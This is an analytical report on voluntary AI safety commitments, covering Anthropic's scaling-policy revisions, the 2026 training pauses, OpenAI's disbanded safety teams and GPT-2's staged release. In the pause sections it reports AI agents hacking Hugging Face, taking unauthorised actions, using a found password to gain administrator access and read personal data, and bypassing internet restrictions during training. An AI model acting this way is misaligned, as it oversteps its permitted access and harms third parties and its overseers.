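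A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), found a larger effect. It followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and adjusted statistically for the kinds of firm that chose to join. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants, while pollution across the sample fell by 4% a year.

The programme may still have served its members' interests. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to the others after the industry had set up its new institution. A better public image can protect a company from its rivals' accidents even if pollution stays the same.

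Nuclear operators had more success with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in 1979 after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. INPO inspects plants and spreads good practice. At a closed annual meeting, it also shows chief executives a ranking of plants from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees judged INPO a surprising success. The title refers to the operators' sense that their fortunes depended on one another's safety.

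Rees wrote a detailed history of one industry, which is a different kind of evidence from the pollution studies. He had no similar operators outside INPO for comparison. Government regulation and enforcement also increased after the accident, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* recounts, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused.

King and Lenox drew on Rees's work to explain why INPO did better than Responsible Care. INPO had fewer companies to manage, and government regulation limited the competition between them. It also had outside enforcement. INPO twice gave its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Responsible Care had neither independent inspectors nor a regulator ready to act on what they found.

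Inspection alone may not have been enough. Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory in 2005, but Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no statistically significant effect on accidents when they studied 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*. Andrew King reports a more encouraging result in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, where he writes that participants had become more likely to have management systems that reduce toxic waste.

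Like nuclear operators, frontier developers are few, and a disaster at one could damage them all. But they compete much harder, and no regulator enforced their voluntary commitments to the White House.

### When safety pays for itself

All of this assumes that a company gains by dropping a safety practice. A company doesn't need a norm to keep a practice that benefits it on balance, whatever its rivals do.

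Other practices may be worthwhile only if rivals keep them too. Suppose customers punish a firm that breaks the norm alone, so that it gets 2 instead of 5. Each firm now does best by matching its rival, because keeping the norm yields 3 rather than 2 if the rival keeps it, and breaking it yields 1 rather than 0 if the rival breaks it. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. If *p* is the chance that the rival keeps the norm, keeping it is better when 3*p* is greater than 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 50%. Firms that are this confident in each other will keep the norm without the threat of a fine.

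Askell and colleagues note that this kind of problem is easier to solve, and it allows a race to the top, in which one company's good practice pressures rivals to copy it. Coordination can still fail if the firms lose confidence in each other, and then neither can gain by returning to the norm alone.

The game that companies are playing probably depends on the safety practice. Customers may notice if a model is unreliable, but few would notice if its developer stopped testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Competition is therefore likely to wear away tests for rare, large-scale harms sooner than tests that also improve the product.

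## The promise to pause development

A promise to stop training puts a company at a greater competitive disadvantage than most other safety norms, because rivals can catch up while it waits. Anthropic made such a promise in September 2023 and replaced it with a weaker one in February 2026. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI both halted some of their training anyway.

### What Anthropic promised

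Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" until it had measures to keep the risks acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the commitment changed, still contained those words.

One of the policy's capability thresholds was the ability to help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. Anthropic grouped the safeguards these thresholds triggered into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered ordinary models, and ASL-3 added stronger defences against misuse and against the theft of model weights. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet tell what much more capable models would need.

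Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) describes what the company would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready:

1. Anthropic would look for a temporary measure that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers or storing its weights on an isolated network.
2. If no temporary measure was good enough, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the weights.
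3. It would monitor new models during training and pause any that became as capable as the first one, until the ASL-3 security standard was in place.

Training could resume once the security standard was in place, even if the defences against misuse were unfinished. The pause therefore mainly protected against theft. It could still be a burden, since Anthropic expected the security standard to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees.

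Anthropic hoped the policy would pressure its own staff to finish safeguards on time and encourage rivals to adopt similar policies. It also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. Anthropic's board could still change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company.

### Early exceptions and revisions

The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". By version 2.1, the competitor clause covered a less extreme case. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival without equivalent safeguards passed a capability threshold, or was about to, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

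Anthropic justified this by arguing that its own contribution to the risk would be small in such a case. But every company can reason this way. Suppose each of five companies would add one percentage point of risk by dropping a safeguard. Once one company drops it, each of the others can call its own contribution small, but if all five drop it, the risk rises by five points.

Anthropic also changed less prominent rules. In an October 2024 review published in its log of revisions, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged the added risk minimal and doubled the interval to six months, arguing that this would prevent rushed testing. That may be right, but it also meant that the company could extend its own deadline after missing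 it.

A more serious dispute began in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that it had not, and questioned what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how the levels worked.

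Anthropic later added that its current policy did define the capabilities that would require ASL-4. According to Obsolete, the original promise had also covered tests to detect when a model was approaching them. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy, though its main page of revisions did not highlight it. The accusation that Anthropic hid the change is therefore weaker than the accusation that it dropped a promise just when it was due.

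### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low regardless of what its rivals did. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version found, it wrote that it could not commit to following the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

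Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, required protection against theft by state-level attackers for any model that could dramatically speed up AI research. Version 3.4 instead recommends roughly that level of security to the industry. For such models, under a redefined threshold, Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of its AI development, test its models' alignment and publish the results.

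Some firm commitments remained. Anthropic still promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections or improve on them. It also added two requirements:

- Risk Reports, published every three to six months, describe the dangers of the company's models and any gaps between its safeguards and its recommendations for the industry. Outside experts must review them in certain circumstances.
- A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists the company's safety goals. Anthropic must publish the roadmap and grade its own progress, but the goals are not "hard commitments".

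Anthropic made several smaller changes before and after the rewrite:

| Version | Effective date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First policy |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Longer interval between tests; new account of how ASLs work |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New weapons threshold; AI research threshold split in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | More kinds of insider excluded from the ASL-3 security standard |
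| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Company plans separated from industry recommendations |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarification that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust may request outside reviews and approve reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Same separation of plans and recommendations |

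Version 3.0 also reversed the clause about competitors. Previously, Anthropic would apply its safeguards unless a rival behaved recklessly. Now it promises to follow the industry recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

The change affects what happens if no company moves first. Two companies that each promise to keep a safeguard unless the other drops it will both start with the safeguard in place. But if each promises to adopt the safeguard only once confident that the other has, both can wait indefinitely without breaking their word. The new clause can therefore work only if companies can check on one another.

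### Anthropic's reasons

Announcing the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) claimed some successes for the old policy. It had pushed the company to build better filters for dangerous content, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Governments had since begun to require such frameworks. A voluntary policy can thus serve as a trial for regulation even if the company later changes it.

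But Anthropic gave three reasons for thinking that the old structure would fail at higher levels of capability.

- It often could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which was not enough to show that they were dangerous. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
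- The US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, so the thresholds were not prompting the collective action that Anthropic had hoped for.
- Some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

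Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but decided that this would undermine the policy's purpose. In version 3.4 of the policy, it also describes a collective-action problem like the one Askell and colleagues analysed. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

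Anthropic weakened the promise in case competition made keeping it harmful, and acknowledged that this had not yet happened. The old competitor clause already covered a reckless rival. It was less help to a company that reached a threshold first and could not meet the required standard, because that company would have had to stop.

The difficulty of the safeguards explains Anthropic's rewrite better than the behaviour of any particular rival. In March 2025, Anthropic called its required safeguards "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning", although it had not yet specified ASL-4. Eleven months later, it thought the higher-level safeguards might be impossible without collective action. A critic can reply that a promise to pause matters only when the safeguards are not ready, and that Anthropic withdrew its promise once it seemed likely that they would not be.

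### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

The Next Web reported that Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown in early June 2026 but did not pause its own development. Within three months, security failures had led both Anthropic and OpenAI to stop some training.

OpenAI was the first to pause, after its AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, hacked the AI model host Hugging Face in July. It paused training on GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, for just over two weeks, then released it to a limited set of users, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer. Its president, Greg Brockman, said it had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

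Anthropic then revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, traces the decision to two incidents the company reported in late July, one involving unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had switched off the models' usual cyber safeguards for testing. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job.

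Anthropic gave more details of its testing failures in October, in the filing for its stock market listing. Four models had reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests because an error had left the test environment connected to the internet. One of them found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system and then accessed someone's personal data. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic found no evidence that the models were trying to evade human oversight.

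OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models again in September. It said an agent had bypassed restrictions on its internet access during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. On 30 November, OpenAI said the pause had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI's use of the past tense suggests that the pause had ended by then.

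The companies kept selling their existing models and releasing new ones. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, three weeks after disclosing its pause. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that made the same point about both companies.

### Proposals to slow down together

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for a slower pace across the industry in an essay on 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He made three proposals:

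- AI companies should admit outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's.
- Democratic governments and the industry should jointly govern the pace of development.
- The United States should seek agreement with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls.

Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whatever its rivals did, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could make Anthropic's new competitor clause more useful by giving each company a reason to believe the others were keeping their safeguards. Amodei also wanted antitrust exemptions so that companies could coordinate, but Altman thought they could start coordinating without them.

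Altman also said that earlier policies, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, had focused mainly on the release of finished models. OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that the work is safe, before any major round of reinforcement learning that it expects to make a model much more capable. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* quotes him insisting that "pacing" did not mean "stopping".

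Others doubted the companies' motives. The investor Michael Burry argued that a slowdown would protect established companies from new competitors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that if Anthropic and OpenAI thought their unreleased models were dangerous, they should slow down on their own without seeking special treatment from regulators. President Trump rejected a significant slowdown because he feared losing the US lead over China, as Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reports.

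Sacks's objection is hard to dismiss because a company can slow its own work without anyone's permission. But if the collective-action argument is right, a company that slows down alone may reduce its own influence more than it reduces the danger. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz took the October filing to mean that Anthropic would act alone in admitting evaluators but would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

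### The delay from November to January

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic went public, Amodei (2026) called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In the same essay, he announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pre-training, the first main stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.

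The delay was meant to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, adds that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

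Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. He described this as a small step towards preventing AI systems from building better versions of themselves without human guidance. He wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the original start date or see when training begins, and that the company decides when the safety work is good enough. Anthropic also decides which research counts as alignment or security work, which is exempt from the 14-day wait. Amodei suggested that an evaluator could judge such cases, but the critic found no provision for anyone to check that the company had waited.

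Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing, where a false statement could have legal consequences. For that reason, even Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably postponed something. But the earlier disclosure also means the November announcement was not entirely new.

The harm to Anthropic is harder to judge. Amodei argued that six weeks is substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, the delay would use up nearly half of its lead. In its October filing, the company had warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

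WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If all progress stopped for six weeks of the year, the other 46 weeks at twice the old speed would still produce as much progress as 92 weeks had before. The delay would stop only part of Anthropic's research, so the true loss would probably be smaller.

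Investors did not seem alarmed by the delay, but the rise in Anthropic's share price is poor evidence that they approved of it. The shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, but a major stock index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy them.

Amodei defended staying in the race by arguing that Anthropic creates a race to the top. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this can work but thinks Anthropic also pushes its rivals to develop more powerful AI. He considers Anthropic's safety standards too low to make that trade worthwhile. He also notes that Amodei concedes a company can lead by example without having the most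 advanced models, which weakens the case for staying at the front.

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. Altman and Brockman called for limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman complained that OpenAI had to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, they wanted common standards partly so that careful developers would not be at a disadvantage.

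They suggested setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Lower perplexity is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. OpenAI promised to publish its scores, which could help rivals compare their progress.

Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a measure for this purpose. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that it is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures, and that the proposal leaves open where the first limit should be and what would happen to a company that broke it. Amodei's plan would instead let government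 agencies or licensed testers block training.

### Whether the norm survived

Anthropic's delay is the best evidence that the promise to pause still held in practice after its wording was weakened. The company postponed a more capable model to protect the weights better, which is close to what step 3 of the old policy required. It did so without a new incident forcing it to, and before any agreement with its rivals.

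The delay still gives outsiders less to rely on than the old promise did. Under version 2.1, Anthropic had to meet a named security standard before it could resume training. Under the current policy, it can choose whether to pause and when to end the pause. A change of leadership or a shortage of money could end the practice without another change to the policy's text.

The summer and September pauses look more like a new norm, in which companies stop training after their models cause a serious security failure. OpenAI followed it even though, as Altman said, the industry's earlier frameworks had focused on releases. This norm may be easier to sustain, since a public failure gives a company's staff, customers and rivals the same reason to accept a delay. But it is less protective than the 2023 promise, which was meant to stop a dangerous model before it caused harm. A company that waits for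 an incident may act too late if the first one is a catastrophe.

Competition has not yet tested either practice very hard. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training over the summer, so neither could gain as much from the other's pause. Both also continued to release products. A stronger test would come if Anthropic's safety work were unfinished in January and a rival had just released a better model.

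## OpenAI's dedicated safety teams

A company that sets up a separate safety team reserves staff, and sometimes computing power, for safety and makes a manager responsible for protecting those resources. Close competition tests this norm because the company can always find more urgent work for the staff. OpenAI has had at least four such teams since 2023. It closed three and denies a report that it closed the fourth.

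| Team | Task | Leaders | Size at the end | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Find ways to control AI much smarter than people | Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike | About 25 | July 2023 to May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Study the risks of AGI and how to reduce them | Miles Brundage | No figure found | Until October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | Promote OpenAI's mission that AGI should benefit everyone | Joshua Achiam | 7 | September 2024 to early 2026 |
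| Preparedness | Measure and reduce catastrophic risks from new models | Aleksander Mądry, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, later Dylan Scandinaro | No figure found | Late 2023 onwards; end disputed |

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

### Superalignment and the 20% pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI. RLHF depends on people judging a model's answers, but OpenAI expected that people could not reliably judge AI much smarter than themselves. The team therefore planned to build an automated researcher roughly as capable as a human one, then use large amounts of computing power to expand its work. Most of OpenAI's earlier alignment team joined, according to AIwire's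 *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

The plan needed computing power as much as staff, and OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". That wording left three points unspecified.

- The schedule. An even schedule would deliver 5% a year, so a little over 4% would have been due when the team closed after ten months. If OpenAI delivered 1% a year at first and most of the rest in the fourth year, less than 1% would have been due.
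- The recipient. OpenAI pledged the computing power to the problem of superintelligence alignment, and it expected "many teams to contribute". It could therefore count work done outside Superalignment.
- The total. The announcement did not give the amount of computing power that OpenAI had secured, so outsiders could not work out what 20% of it was.

The phrase "to date" also fixed the amount at its July 2023 level. If OpenAI's computing power later grew tenfold, the pledged amount would be 2% of the new total. This would be drift, because growth would make the pledge less important without changing its text.

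*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller share of a budget that OpenAI reviewed every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between reviews. One source said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. The team did publish research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

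These sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. When Leike resigned, he publicly supported their account, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Falling short of 20% after ten months did not necessarily break the pledge, because its four-year period runs until July 2027. The refusals are stronger evidence against OpenAI, because even if it meant to deliver most of the computing power later, it would still have had reason to approve some of the requests.

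The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members tried to fire Sam Altman, while one said it had existed from the start. Sutskever never returned to work at OpenAI after Altman's reinstatement. Several sources thought he had been the only person on the team with enough influence to get it more computing power.

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Less than ten days later, it created a Safety and Security Committee to advise its board (Fortune, 2024). Altman was one of the committee's first members, but by September he had left and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor, had become chair. Aaron Holmes of The Information said at the time of the change that the new structure appeared to put more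 power directly under Altman.

OpenAI replaced a dedicated team with a general expectation that its research groups would work on alignment, a change that Mahoney and Thelen would call displacement. The committee was an example of what they call layering, because it added oversight above the existing staff. It could question safety decisions, but it could not do the research the team had left unfinished.

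### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Brundage's resignation in October 2024 ended AGI Readiness. In his message to staff, which The Obsolete Newsletter reproduced, he wrote that the economic research group would move under OpenAI's new chief economist, the other members would join various teams, and some projects would go to Mission Alignment, which Achiam was then building.

Moving people to new teams did not guarantee that they could continue their old work. Rosie Campbell, a former member of AGI Readiness, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Her team had been particularly concerned that a few companies might come to control most advanced AI. According to the news site Piedmont Exedra, Campbell said she could have looked for another job at OpenAI but left because she saw no opportunity to do the work she wanted. She is one witness, and Musk's lawyers called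 her, but her account shows how a company can lose the people working on a subject even when it offers them all other jobs.

The Mission Alignment team lasted about 16 months. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". He resigned in July 2026, according to Gizmodo.

Mission Alignment was closer to a successor to AGI Readiness, some of whose projects it inherited, than to Superalignment. On that view, OpenAI displaced one small team with another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) describes Mission Alignment as Superalignment's successor, but Superalignment had more than three times as many people and a technical problem to solve, while Mission Alignment promoted the company's purpose. The end of Mission Alignment fits none of the four kinds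 of change well, because OpenAI does not appear to have replaced it with another team.

More than half of OpenAI's employees focused on AGI safety left within a few months in 2024, according to Fortune reporting cited by the Obsolete Newsletter. Meanwhile, the company grew from about 770 employees to 1,700 over roughly the year to October 2024. Even if the safety staff had stayed the same size, its share of the workforce would have fallen by more than half.

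### The dispute over Preparedness

The Preparedness team had the most direct influence on releases. Its staff tested new models for the dangerous abilities listed in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

The Preparedness team's leadership changed often. OpenAI moved Mądry to other research in July 2024, and his replacement, Candela, stepped down in the spring of 2025. A spokesperson then told Obsolete that several teams already shared the preparedness work. The Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee under Sandhini Agarwal, had taken over decisions about which safeguards a model needed. In February 2026, OpenAI hired Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead Preparedness, and he held the post for about five months.

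In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. According to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, the newspaper wrote that existing groups would continue the work, with different teams responsible for areas such as cybersecurity and biological risks.

OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson said the team still existed and had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself. All of them reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) corrected an earlier story and reported that the only change was Scandinaro's departure from the post. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by 18 August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*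 (2026).

Both accounts describe senior specialists who each handle one kind of risk, and neither names a new head of Preparedness. They differ on whether those specialists still form a team. OpenAI's statement is good evidence that the work continued, but it does not name anyone below Jain who compares the risks across all three areas. The spokesperson's remarks in 2025 suggest that OpenAI had begun to spread the work out more than a year before the reported closure.

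By the Financial Times' account, this was displacement, because specialists in several teams replaced one central team. OpenAI says the team kept its name and purpose. Conversion could still happen later if the team's specialists came to spend their time helping products meet release dates instead of judging whether the products were safe to release.

### Independence or closer contact

The change to Preparedness followed a larger reorganisation. In July 2026, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice president of both research and safety. The head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left, and Jain replaced him, at first temporarily.

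Chen's explanation was that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes him saying that safety staff would have "an earlier and more direct role" in major decisions. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar argument in August for bringing research, safety and security closer together.

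The argument has some force because safety researchers who work beside developers can find a problem early in training, when it is easier to fix. A central team may write warnings that the people building the model never act on. Critics reply that a safety team inside a research division has less power to delay or block a product. Jain reports to Glaese, who also has research goals to meet, so Glaese may settle a dispute between safety and research before anyone higher up hears of it.

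Which side is right probably depends on the task. People designing a safeguard need to understand the model and work closely with its developers, but whoever decides whether the safeguard is good enough needs to be able to refuse without harming their own project. Chen's explanation makes that independence more important, because shorter release cycles leave less time to settle a disagreement. The board's committee could provide some of it, but the committee's members depend on staff to tell them about problems.

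Making a safety team separate is not enough by itself. OpenAI's Superalignment team was separate and still could not get the chips it asked for. A more independent team would have a budget that other executives could not cut during the year and a leader who could take disagreements to the board.

The order of events in the summer of 2026 has encouraged both sides:

1. On 10 July, Wired reported the merger of safety and research.
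2. Between 11 and 13 July, by OpenAI's account, its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI traced the attack to them on 20 July.
3. At the end of July, according to the Financial Times, OpenAI disbanded Preparedness.
4. In early August, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because its cyber abilities might have reached the framework's critical level.

The merger came before the attack, so it cannot have been a response. The reported change to Preparedness came afterwards, but companies often plan reorganisations weeks ahead, and OpenAI may have decided on the change before it knew about the attack. The dates also do not show that the reorganisation made the attack possible.

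OpenAI still held back a model after the change, as defenders can point out. But The Next Web notes that OpenAI has not said who made that decision. The company was also facing questions about a recent hack, which gave it good reason to be cautious however it organised its staff. Internal records would be better evidence if they showed who recommended a delay and whether anyone overruled them.

Experienced people also left during these weeks, which could weaken safety work under either structure. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke, Achiam, the head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Agarwal, who had run the committee that decided which safeguards models needed.

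### Growth in safety staffing

OpenAI added some capacity for safety research in April 2026, when it started a fellowship that invites outside researchers to do independent safety and alignment work at the company. Fellows can add to what OpenAI knows, but as temporary researchers they have little power over model releases.

Anthropic transferred about 150 engineers during its summer pause and more than 100 employees in November. Each group was at least four times the size of Superalignment when that team closed. Anthropic made these transfers despite competition, even though they took engineers away from products it could sell.

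But the numbers are not directly comparable. Many of the engineers who moved in the summer were protecting computer systems from intruders and from Anthropic's own models, while Superalignment was studying how to control future models. The summer transfers were also temporary, a case of layering in which Anthropic added people to its existing safety work without promising to keep them there.

Meta followed a course closer to OpenAI's. In November 2023 it broke up its Responsible AI team, which worked on problems such as bias in Meta's products, and moved most of the members to the group building generative AI. This was again displacement, with safety work moving into product development, though the team's concerns were different from Superalignment's.

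Temporary transfers suit an emergency because a company can make them quickly, but it can reverse them just as quickly. Outsiders can at least notice when a permanent team closes, even a weak one. Journalists reported the end of Superalignment within days, but they might never learn that a few dozen engineers had gone back to product work.

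## Holding back a finished model

A company that withholds a finished model has already paid to train it but cannot yet sell it. OpenAI held back GPT-2 for nine months in 2019. Developers then found other ways to control their models, and delays became much shorter. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began withholding models again.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and the finished model could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced the model on 14 February and gave "concerns about malicious applications" as the reason for keeping the full version private.

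OpenAI's later report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), lists the feared uses, including fake news, emails impersonating real people and automated abuse on social media. Larger models tended to write better, so the company released four versions from smallest to largest, measured by their number of parameters (the values adjusted during training).

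| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Also published |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Paper describing GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four versions; a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | First report on the staged release |
| November | 1,558 million | Updated report; a stronger detector |

Between releases, OpenAI watched what people did with the smaller versions. It also formed partnerships with four research groups:

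- Cornell University tested whether readers believed fake news written by GPT-2. Readers found hand-picked stories from the 355-million version credible about 66% of the time. The figure for the two larger versions was about 75%, similar to real New York Times articles.
- The Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and found that it quickly picked up each ideology.
- The University of Oregon studied the model's biases.
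- The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise GPT-2's text after someone had trained the model further.

OpenAI's own detector recognised text from the full GPT-2 model with about 95% accuracy, which is less useful than it sounds when machine-written text is rare. Suppose GPT-2 wrote 100 of 10,000 articles and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would catch 95 of GPT-2's articles but also flag 495 written by people, so more than four in five of the flagged articles would be human-written.

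OpenAI and its partners could have done most of this research on a model nobody else had. Only monitoring real users depended on releasing the smaller versions first. OpenAI found people discussing misuse on public forums but no sign that they had the skills or plans to carry it out. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that such monitoring could easily miss governments and sophisticated criminals.

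### Objections and replication

The online magazine The Gradient published essays for and against releasing all of GPT-2, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* and *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. One objection to withholding the model was that society had already coped with Photoshop, which people also use to make fakes. The second essay replied that fake media had never been so easy to generate, and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

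Rowan Zellers and colleagues, who had built a similar model called GROVER, raised a more technical objection. They argued that releasing such models helps defenders, because a model that writes fake news is also good at spotting it. But OpenAI found that a detector based on RoBERTa, a different kind of model, worked better than one based on a GPT-2 of the same size. Defenders therefore needed samples of GPT-2's writing more than the model itself, and OpenAI had published samples in May.

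Replication was a bigger problem for OpenAI. By August, it knew of five groups that had reproduced the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. Researchers at Brown University published their version that month, partly to show that it could be done. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to publish his but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought the replications had made OpenAI's caution pointless. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and nonprofits, called the staged release "a useful experiment".

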